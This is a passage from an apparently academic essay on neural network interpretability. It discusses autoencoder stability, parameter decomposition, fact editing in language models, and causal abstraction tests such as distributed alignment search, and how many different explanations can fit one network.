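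All the autoencoders for a given layer describe the same network with the same weights, so they differ only in how they describe it, which is not multiple realisation. How much they differ depends on the method. Autoencoders that use a ReLU and a penalty agreed more with one another than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

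*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. It reports that the latents that reappear under other seeds account for most of the autoencoders' success in reconstructing activations and preserving the network's predictions. The unstable ones contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In a synthetic model whose true features were known, some features occupied several dimensions. The autoencoders found the same subspace each time but divided it along different directions, so their latents could differ even when they had found the same feature. The circles in networks that do addition are also two-dimensional, so a plane would be a better unit of explanation for them than any single direction.

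### Splitting the weights

An autoencoder can identify the features present in a layer without explaining how the weights turned them into those of the next. A transcoder goes a step further by predicting a layer's output from its input, but it replaces the layer with a wider network of a different form. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed dividing the weights themselves, in a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write the list of all the weights as a sum of components, θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C, and impose three conditions:

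- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The example of three features in two dimensions shows how these conditions can select features rather than neurons. The weights that turn the features into activations are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
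| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The components could be the rows, one per neuron, or the columns, one per feature. Either set adds up to the full table. But if only feature 2 is present, the network needs both rows and just one column, because it multiplies the other two columns by zero. With one feature present at a time, it needs one column per input but 5/3 rows on average. The second condition therefore favours columns, and it doesn't refer to what the features stand for.

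For each input, Braun and colleagues' method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, then reruns the network with only the k components that contribute most. Training adjusts the components so that they sum to the original weights, each has a low rank, and the reruns reproduce the original outputs. A matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, has the form uvᵀ. It turns an input x into (v · x)u, so it responds to one direction, v, and produces output along another, u. On toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered features from superposition and identified representations spread across layers.

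*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, keeps the three conditions but changes the test. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one components, and a second network predicts how necessary each component is for a given input. The method checks these predictions by shrinking the supposedly unnecessary components by random amounts. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone does. A decomposition could also pass that easier test by using a separate component for every input, as in a lookup table. Random shrinking would leave some of those components partly on for the wrong input, which would ruin the output.

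### From toy networks to language models

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test stricter by searching for the most damaging combination of removals instead of choosing at random. They applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, apart from the matrices that convert words to and from activations. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training left only about 10,000 in use, and the model needed about 205 of these at each position in a text.

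Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. One is active on the word "it", for example, and another on words like "and", "or" and "but". The pieces also extend across attention heads, which researchers usually treat as units. Each head is a part of an attention layer that selects information from earlier in the text. One head in this model attends mainly to the previous word, but this behaviour depends on a pair of pieces whose weights are spread over several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them.

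Splitting was not a problem, since between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly different count) stayed in use when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active latents grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary. But the pieces varied with the random seed. The average similarity between a piece's direction and its closest match in another run was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training and 0.6 to 0.8 for transcoders trained in the usual way. A method can therefore give a stable number of parts without finding the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions and no single correct one.

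The decomposition is also incomplete. When run with only the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition should be more robust, but argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversarial search can add up tiny effects from circuits that hardly matter.

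Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, worked with larger models by relaxing the conditions. They decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, and then all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together. Their components have to reproduce a matrix's output on typical inputs but don't have to add up to its weights. Each component belongs to one feature of an autoencoder trained at the same time and is active only when that feature is active.

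To test how coherent the components are, they showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

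This is a poor result for the stricter method, though the comparison does not favour it, because its training signal comes mainly from the model's final output, which is far from a single matrix inside a deep network. The two methods also differ in what they produce, since components that do not sum to the weights describe what a matrix usually does and may not be parts of it. Linking these components to features makes them easier to label but probably also dependent on the seed, since Cao and colleagues use a variant of the TopK design, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable. The largest language model that anyone has reported splitting under the original conditions appears to be the one with 67 million parameters.

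### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

If researchers find where a network stores something, one would expect that to be the best place to change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers in which language models store facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the activations for "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring the activations in certain middle layers brought the correct answer back. They then altered the weights of such a layer, and the model gave a different answer, as intended.

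Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) asked whether the edits worked because they were made in the layers where the facts were stored. For many facts and layers in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they compared how strongly the first test pointed to a layer with how well an edit in that layer replaced the fact. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success well, and adding the first test's results barely improved the prediction.

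A likely reason is that every layer in such a model adds its output to a running total that all later layers use. A strong enough addition at any of many points can change the answer, so many layers are causes of the answer in Woodward's sense. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer is where the network stores the fact.

More recent experiments use smaller units than layers. Cao and colleagues estimated which components most affected a chosen feature and removed them from the weights. In Qwen-3-8B, the resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed the same number of components at random. For components found with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the figure was 0.9, no better than chance. Cao and colleagues' result with their own components is encouraging but does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because the estimate already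 predicts the effect of removing a component, whereas installing a new fact requires the network to do something it did not do before.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried an edit of the second sort. In their small model they found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the direction it produces with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They admit that they chose an easy case. For comparison, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the same weight matrix, to have the same effect. With 947 training examples, the adapter changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten examples, it did better than the hand edit on the text around the emoticons but worse on text in general. The comparison was not fully independent of the decomposition, though, because the researchers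 had used the emoticon piece to select the adapter's training examples.

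## Causal abstraction as a test of a high-level description

When Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their model completes emoticons, they showed that one piece of the weights affects those completions. To show that a description of a network's steps is correct, researchers have to use it to predict the results of many changes inside the network and then make those changes. Causal abstraction is a mathematical condition for these predictions to count as correct. It can replace bridge laws in Fodor's schema because it connects each term of the high-level description to states of the network.

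In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) ask what would make a causal model of a person in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions a faithful abstraction of one in terms of neurons alone.

### Two routes to one result

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and fixing its value, much as in Woodward's account of causes. In a neural network, the low-level variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the weights determine the rules. A high-level model has fewer variables, such as "the number of inputs that are on".

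An alignment map, written τ, specifies which low-level states count as which values of the high-level variables. A second map, ω, pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the high-level model. Given an intervention i on the network, a researcher can find its high-level result in two ways. One is to carry out i, let the network run, and translate the final state with τ. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry out ω(i) on the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same result:

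τ(network after i) = high-level model after ω(i)

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) proposed a condition of this form, which they called exact transformation. They use a heated gas as an example that meets the condition. Working out how heating changes the motion of every particle and then calculating the temperature and pressure gives the same answers as reasoning about temperature and pressure from the start.

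Their example of failure is total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart. So some trials found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced the disease. No model with only the total can match a model that includes LDL and HDL separately, because the total groups together states with different effects.

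Beckers and Halpern thought exact transformation was too permissive, partly because choosing ω separately from τ could hide important differences between the models. In their stricter versions, τ determines ω. They expected the most useful version to be constructive abstraction, which sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping clusters and maps each cluster to one high-level variable.

Even then, a high-level model may be correct for only some interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, and two advertisements that each affect everyone in a group the same way. A model with only the three group totals correctly predicts the effects of the advertisements. But if someone bribes one voter, it is unclear how to represent this as an intervention on the totals, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters. Changing one of a person's neurons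 may likewise correspond to no particular change in what the person believes.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) adapt the theory to neural networks. They show that any alignment of this kind amounts to three operations: ignoring some low-level variables, merging others into clusters, and merging values. They illustrate merging values with Yablo's pigeon, for which scarlet and crimson can become the single value "red".

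### The test on two small networks

Networks A and B both detect whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is on. Suppose someone proposes that they do it by counting. The high-level model has a variable S, the number of inputs that are on, and outputs 1 if S = 1 and 0 otherwise. We can list the hidden states that go with each value of S:

| S | Hidden units (h₁, h₂) in A | Hidden units (h₁, h₂) in B |
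|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

In network A, each hidden state corresponds to exactly one value of S, so the table is an alignment map. We can test this map with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the source, and record the hidden pair (h₁, h₂). We then run the network on another input, the base, but replace its hidden pair with the recorded one. In the high-level model, we set S to its value for the source. For example, if the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), the high-level model predicts an output of 1, and network A outputs 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. The high-level model's predictions are correct for all 16 combinations of base and source.

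If the researcher aligns S with h₁ alone, only 10 of the 16 predictions are right, even though h₁ equals S for every input and anyone who only recorded the network would conclude that h₁ represents the count. For example, if the base is (0, 0) and h₁ comes from the source (1, 1), then h₁ is 2 while h₂ stays at 0. The network outputs 2, but the high-level model predicts 0. A unit can therefore carry perfect information about a variable without playing that variable's whole causal role. This is a reason for caution about the monkey experiments, where the researchers predicted reaches from recordings.

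The pair (2, 0) never occurs when network A runs normally, so one could object that the test of h₁ is unfair because the researcher forced the network into a state that training never prepared it for. Interventions on part of a layer often raise this worry. It applies to successes as well as failures, since a network might respond to an artificial state as predicted, but through a route it never uses when it runs normally.

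Network B has no alignment map from its hidden units to S, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the hidden state (0, 0), which would have to count as both S = 0 and S = 2. Geiger and colleagues note that when this happens, the relation of abstraction does not hold for that alignment. No other description of the hidden layer would help, since its state is the same for both inputs.

This failure does not appear in the outputs. If we replace both of B's hidden units, the network gives its answer for the source, and so does the counting model. All 16 predictions are right, although B does not count. Comparing outputs after an intervention is a stricter test than comparing them without one, but it cannot replace checking that the map exists.

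A coarser description fits both networks. Let D be 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and let the output equal D. In B, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as D = 1, and (0, 0) counts as D = 0. In A, (1, 0) counts as D = 1, while (0, 0) and (2, 1) both count as D = 0. But D is just the correct answer, so this description doesn't explain how either network computes it.

### Swaps that change both answers

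An interchange intervention is more informative when it replaces only part of what the output depends on. Geiger and colleagues use a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

In the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, and in the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the second does. The algorithm answers "false" for both. If we transfer the result for the first pair from the source to the base, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers "true". A network that follows the algorithm must therefore answer "true" after the corresponding transfer, even though it answers "false" for both original inputs.

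Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four hidden neurons for each pair. Three shapes and four positions give 81 possible inputs. Testing either intermediate result alone requires a base input and a source input, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Testing both at once requires a base and two separate sources, which gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. They checked by computer that the network passes every test.

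Nobody can check a language model this thoroughly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study large models aim for approximate causal abstraction. They usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the rate at which the two agree without any intervention. The measure is an average over the inputs that the researchers chose, so it can be high even if the two never agree on some rare kind of input. Geiger and colleagues think that different uses call for different measures and that safety may require a perfect match on some inputs.

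### Variables spread over many neurons

In a trained network, no set of neurons may correspond to a high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 only if both its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two hidden neurons store the inputs in a coordinate system that has been turned by 20 degrees:

- n₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- n₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Suppose the base input is (1, 0) and the source input is (0, 1), and we want to transfer x₂ from the source to the base. The network should then output 1. If we transfer the second neuron's value instead, the hidden state becomes (0.94, 0.94), which no input produces, and the network outputs 0. The transfer works if we first undo the rotation of both hidden states, which gives (1, 0) for the base and (0, 1) for the source. We then replace the base's second coordinate with the source's to get (1, 1). Rotating this result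 gives the hidden state (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs 1.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to find such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance, called distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Choose a high-level model and a layer of the network, and start with some rotation Q.
2. Turn the activations h of the base and the source into z = Qh.
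3. Replace the coordinates of z that are supposed to encode the variable with those of the source, and turn the result back with Q⁻¹.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the high-level model predicts.
5. Adjust Q to bring them closer, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat with other inputs.

The remaining coordinates hold everything the high-level model leaves out, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats as irrelevant to the behaviour. Training rewards agreement with the high-level model, so the score on the training examples is not a fair test. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures accuracy on interventions not used in training.

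In small networks, the method found perfect alignments for sameness between two things and entailment between two words, as "poodle" entails "dog". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* also reports that the representation of entailment could be divided into representations of which words were present, while the representation of sameness could not be divided in this way. A description with a single variable for entailment can therefore pass the test even though the network stores the two words separately. To detect this, a researcher has to test a more detailed description as well.

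### A language model that compares prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave an early demonstration of the method on a language model with billions of parameters, using a simple task. They instructed Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, to say yes only if an item cost between, for instance, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. They then gave it a price, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

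Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- **Lower limit:** a variable records whether the price is above the lower limit, and the last step also checks the upper one.
- **Both limits:** two variables record the two comparisons, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- **Midpoint:** the algorithm finds the middle of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
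- **Whole range:** a single variable stores both limits, and the last step checks whether the price lies between them.

Their correct answers are identical, so only changes inside the model can distinguish them. Suppose the base input has a range of 3 to 8 dollars and a price of 2, while the source input has a range of 1 to 5 dollars and a price of 9. Both answers are no. If we transfer the result of the lower-limit comparison from the source to the base, the base price counts as above its lower limit and is still below its upper one, so the answer should become yes.

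Wu and colleagues extended distributed alignment search so that training also determines how many coordinates a variable occupies. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and several positions in the text. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy after swaps | Baseline with random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
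| Both limits | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Whole range | 72% | about 60% |

The two algorithms that compare the price with a limit fit Alpaca much better than the other two, especially relative to their baselines. These two are compatible, since the first is the second with one variable ignored. Each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the layer's dimensions.

The search could also have succeeded by chance, because the rotation contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore applied the method to the first layer of a model of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task. Some of the alignments it found scored as high as 69 per cent, about the score from always guessing the most common answer (66 per cent), but they scored zero when the researchers changed the inputs or instructions. In Alpaca, by contrast, an alignment trained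 on a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars reached 95 per cent on a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. Others still reached 83 per cent when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when the model had to answer "True" or "False". These results are better evidence than the main scores, because an alignment that fitted the training examples by chance would be unlikely to keep working after such changes.

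All four algorithms describe a system that makes no mistakes, whereas Alpaca was wrong 15 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues note that a high-level model could score 100 per cent if it also predicted the errors. These algorithms do not explain the mistakes, so they cannot show whether Alpaca follows such rules exactly or only approximates them, as Smolensky would expect. The low scores of the other two algorithms are not conclusive either, because the search looks only for variables that a rotation can separate and may miss a variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

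In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the method on networks small enough that they could examine every possible set of neurons. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and did the same task as networks A and B. Two different algorithms each passed with a perfect score, and each passed in more than one place in the network. Wu and colleagues had already written that a perfect score identifies a correct structure, but perhaps not the only one.

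### Causal abstraction and local reduction

An alignment map must assign each low-level state only one value of a high-level variable, but it can assign the same value to any number of low-level states. In network B, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as D = 1. Multiple realisability therefore does not prevent this kind of reduction. The reduction fails only when one low-level state would need two different high-level values, as with the count in network B. Cross-classification also includes this second case, but Pylyshyn's examples give little support for it.

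With an exact map, we can derive the high-level generalisation from the weights, as Nagel's account of reduction requires. In network B, for example, the states that count as D = 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output is h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in both cases, so whenever D = 1 the output is 1. This derivation has the same form as Sober's. Fodor would object that "(1, 0) or (0, 1)" is not a kind, and causal abstraction by itself does not require it to be one. But researchers who use distributed alignment search do restrict the map, by requiring that each variable be readable from a few directions in the activations. Some such restriction is necessary, because there are proofs that the test can become trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

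Causal abstraction is also local, like the reductions that Kim proposed for one type of physical structure at a time. Here, that type is usually a single set of weights. A map between a high-level description and those weights is far more useful than a law about Block's "Ned-pain-now", because it can predict what the network will do with inputs it has never received. The alignment that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca made such predictions when they carried it over from one range of prices to another. They also carried it over to new instructions, but not to another trained model. Even reordering the neurons would make the old map useless, although it would be easy to correct.

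To say what networks A and B have in common, we have to say that some states in each represent that the inputs differ. The two maps alone do not group these states together. In A, the state (2, 1) counts as D = 0, and in B it never occurs. Someone with both maps but without the label "D" could recover it by checking which inputs produce which states, but they would be working out again what the states represent. Wu and colleagues likewise had to think of the comparison with a lower limit before they could search for it in Alpaca.

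## When too many descriptions fit the same network

Before researchers had to restrict their alignment maps, philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

### The rock and the lamp

Putnam once defined pain by a table of internal states and the transitions between them. In 1988 he turned against this view, arguing that every ordinary object satisfies every such table with a finite number of states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* outlines his proof, which uses a clock to distinguish the object's physical states over time and "or" to group them into the states in the table.

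A lamp with a push button is a simple two-state automaton. It is either off or on, and a press changes its state while a pause does not. Suppose the lamp starts off, and someone presses the button, presses it again, waits, and presses it once more. The lamp goes through the states off, on, off, off, on. We can make a rock do the same:

1. Record the rock's exact physical state at five successive moments, r₁ to r₅. The rock is always warming, cooling or wearing away very slightly, so no two of these states are the same.
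2. Count r₁, r₃ and r₄ as "off", and r₂ and r₅ as "on".
3. Sort four successive states of the rock's surroundings in the same way, counting three of them as presses and the third in the sequence as a pause.

The rock now goes through the same sequence as the lamp, and we could match it to any other automaton by choosing a different grouping. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that, under some description, even a wall runs any program we like.

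David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. His definition, which Egan (2012) quotes in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, requires that whatever counts as a given state and input reliably cause something that counts as the correct next state. This must hold for every rule of the automaton, whether or not the rule was used on a particular occasion. If nobody had pressed the button a second time, the lamp would have stayed on, but the rock might have gone into a state that is not on our list, and nothing about the rock makes that state count as "on".

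Chalmers's condition excludes the rock but not every unwanted case. A clerk could record each press and pause in a notebook. If we count the notebook as "off" when it lists an even number of presses and "on" otherwise, it matches the lamp whatever people do with the button. By grouping its possible contents differently, we could match the same notebook to any other automaton with the same inputs, although the notebook only stores those inputs. Chalmers makes such matches harder by describing a complicated computation as having several components at once, each of which needs its own physical part.

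Egan adds that whatever uses a system must be able to tell its computational states apart. Nobody could use a rock as a calculator, even if some of its microscopic states happened to mirror addition, because people could not distinguish those states. In a brain, the users are other neural processes, which probably cannot respond to such tiny differences either.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

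A layer of a neural network can resemble the clerk's notebook. If every input produces different activations, the layer contains a complete record of the input, and a flexible enough map can group those records in any way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, on five assumptions:

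- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in enough layers, to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

No two inputs share the same activations, so the map can assign to each input's activations the values the algorithm would compute for that input. When a researcher transfers one of these values from a source input to a base input, the algorithm determines what the output should be. Some activations produce that output, so the map only has to send the new combination to them. Such a map in effect contains a table of every case, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

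Network B does not meet these assumptions because two of its input pairs share a hidden state, and no map can recover the count from the hidden layer. If we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x + y − 1), with an outgoing weight of 0, the four input pairs produce four different hidden states, and h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ equals the number of inputs that are on. The alignment map then exists, and if we replace the whole hidden layer, the counting model predicts all 16 results correctly, even though the unit that made the map possible has no effect on the output.

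Sutter and colleagues also tested how easy such maps are to find in practice. They trained a small network on the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, they found the comparisons much more easily in the first two layers than in the third, as earlier researchers had. With more flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent. One algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent whatever map they used, probably because their maps were still too small. A map that exists in theory may therefore be hard to find.

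They then tested language models on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. The Pythia models they tested had between 31 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with every model, and the alignment was perfect even when the models had random weights. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

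The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so these results go beyond it. The most likely explanation is that the map, which is itself a neural network, learned to do the task that the language model could not. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data.

The paper's title refers to the resulting choice between allowing only linear maps, which may miss whatever a network encodes in other ways, and allowing more flexible maps, with no principled limit on how flexible they can be.

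### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example was the network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that does the same task as networks A and B. They searched it in two ways.

In one search, they started with the network's parts. They tried every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, and found 85 that gave all the right answers without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations of every neuron. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, or about 536 per circuit, even when they counted interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same.

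In the other search, they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect alignments, not counting redundant ones.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

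Some of this variety may be real. If a network contains two subnetworks that can each do the task, an accurate description should mention both. The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to explain this way. In Network B, for example, the two hidden units are never on together, so the last step could be "or" or "exactly one of". Both fit every state that the network reaches by itself. If we force both units on, the output is 2, which fits neither, so the network's behavior gives no basis for choosing between them.

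Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Stricter criteria are needed to learn how the network really works, such as requiring an explanation to account for every low-level state or to justify each component it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that strong enough criteria will always be available.

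The practical attitude is reasonable as long as the explanations predict the same results for everything one intends to do with the network. Two algorithms that pass the same swap tests may still lead an engineer to expect different results from changing a particular weight, and then at most one of them can predict the result correctly.

### Asking only whether two networks are alike

Sun and Toneva's test compares networks without requiring anyone to choose a description. It is based on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. On the task with two names, for example, they could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model instead of its 2.8-billion-parameter model.

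Sun and Toneva also compared tasks within one model. GPT-2 can name a word's part of speech if the prompt contains a few examples, and they asked whether it predicts the next word of ordinary text in a similar way. The score was 0.48 across all words and punctuation marks, and no higher for articles or prepositions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. This is interesting because nobody knows how to write down an algorithm for predicting text in general.

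The proposal only partly avoids the problem of having too many explanations. The variants of a model depend on which circuit Sun and Toneva start from, and even a tiny network may have 85 circuits. They measure similarity by how well a linear map turns one set of representations into another, the same restriction used in distributed alignment search. They also accept that interpretations are equivalent only relative to a chosen level of detail.

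### Linear maps and parasite features

Restricting maps to linear ones has some basis in how networks work, because each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can use a linearly encoded value in a single step. This is close to Egan's condition about use, with later layers using the value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists studies that found linearly encoded variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, among other tasks.

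Whether all variables are linear is an empirical question, and there are exceptions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a pattern stored which symbol it was, while its size stored the symbol's position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lay along one line, and no linear map could separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model, although some features of these models need more than one dimension.

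But even if a network's own variables are all linear, a linear map can find one that the network does not use. Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its number as n (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). It uses only n to choose between "is" and "are". A researcher describes the same states with two new coordinates, u = g and v = n − g:

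| | g | n | u | v | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| The first sentence with u from the second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Since n = v + u, changing u while holding v fixed also changes n. The swap therefore makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a variable a parasite feature. A parasite feature links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper proves that linear maps can create these links under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations can do so under stricter ones.

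Sutter and colleagues found this link in a real model, Pythia 1B. It would not mislead anyone, because the model normally continues both sentences with "is". Their other example is more worrying, because it concerns an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues looked for this carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to find it, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. If they replaced the carried digit with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the model was supposed to answer 81 instead of 91. Such swaps usually worked in the best layers.

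They then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. If the model used those two dimensions to carry digits, it should have made many more mistakes without them. The result is not conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it is good evidence that the map had created the variable.

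Removing what a map identifies is a useful check because the result depends on the network rather than on which description someone prefers. It also reveals the idle unit in the enlarged network B, since removing that unit would change nothing.

### Simplicity and mistakes

Many researchers would choose the simplest explanation that fits. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues examined, this rule did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. How simple an algorithm looks also depends on the vocabulary we write it in. Network B's task takes one step in a language with a single word for "exactly one of", but several in a language with only "and", "or" and "not".

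A preference for simplicity can still be necessary. Suppose a network compares pairs of shapes correctly, except that it treats one particular square and triangle as the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that an algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. But if we judge the network by that algorithm, it never makes a mistake. To say that it misrepresents the square and triangle as the same, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well. Many philosophers think a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, so the choice of algorithm affects whether we can speak of representation at all.

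The preference may have some factual basis. If a larger system corrects the network's answer, for example by further training, the simpler algorithm describes the behaviour that the corrections move the network towards. Without such correction, it is harder to see why the exception should count as a mistake rather than as part of what the network computes.

### New inputs

Generalisation is a better test than simplicity because a researcher has no control over whether a prediction about a new input comes true. Testing on new inputs exposed the maps that had learned to handle particular names, and it distinguished Wu and colleagues' alignments in Alpaca from those in a model with random weights. Chalmers's reply to Putnam relies on the same point, since a grouping made after the event predicts nothing about other events.

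However, the researcher decides which inputs count as new. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on random networks did well on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names changed too. Parasite features can also pass such tests. If one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects in general, a map that links it to the verb will keep working on new sentences. Generalisation therefore shows that a map captures a stable regularity in how the network responds to swaps, but the network may not rely on that regularity when nobody intervenes.

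### Patterns that compress

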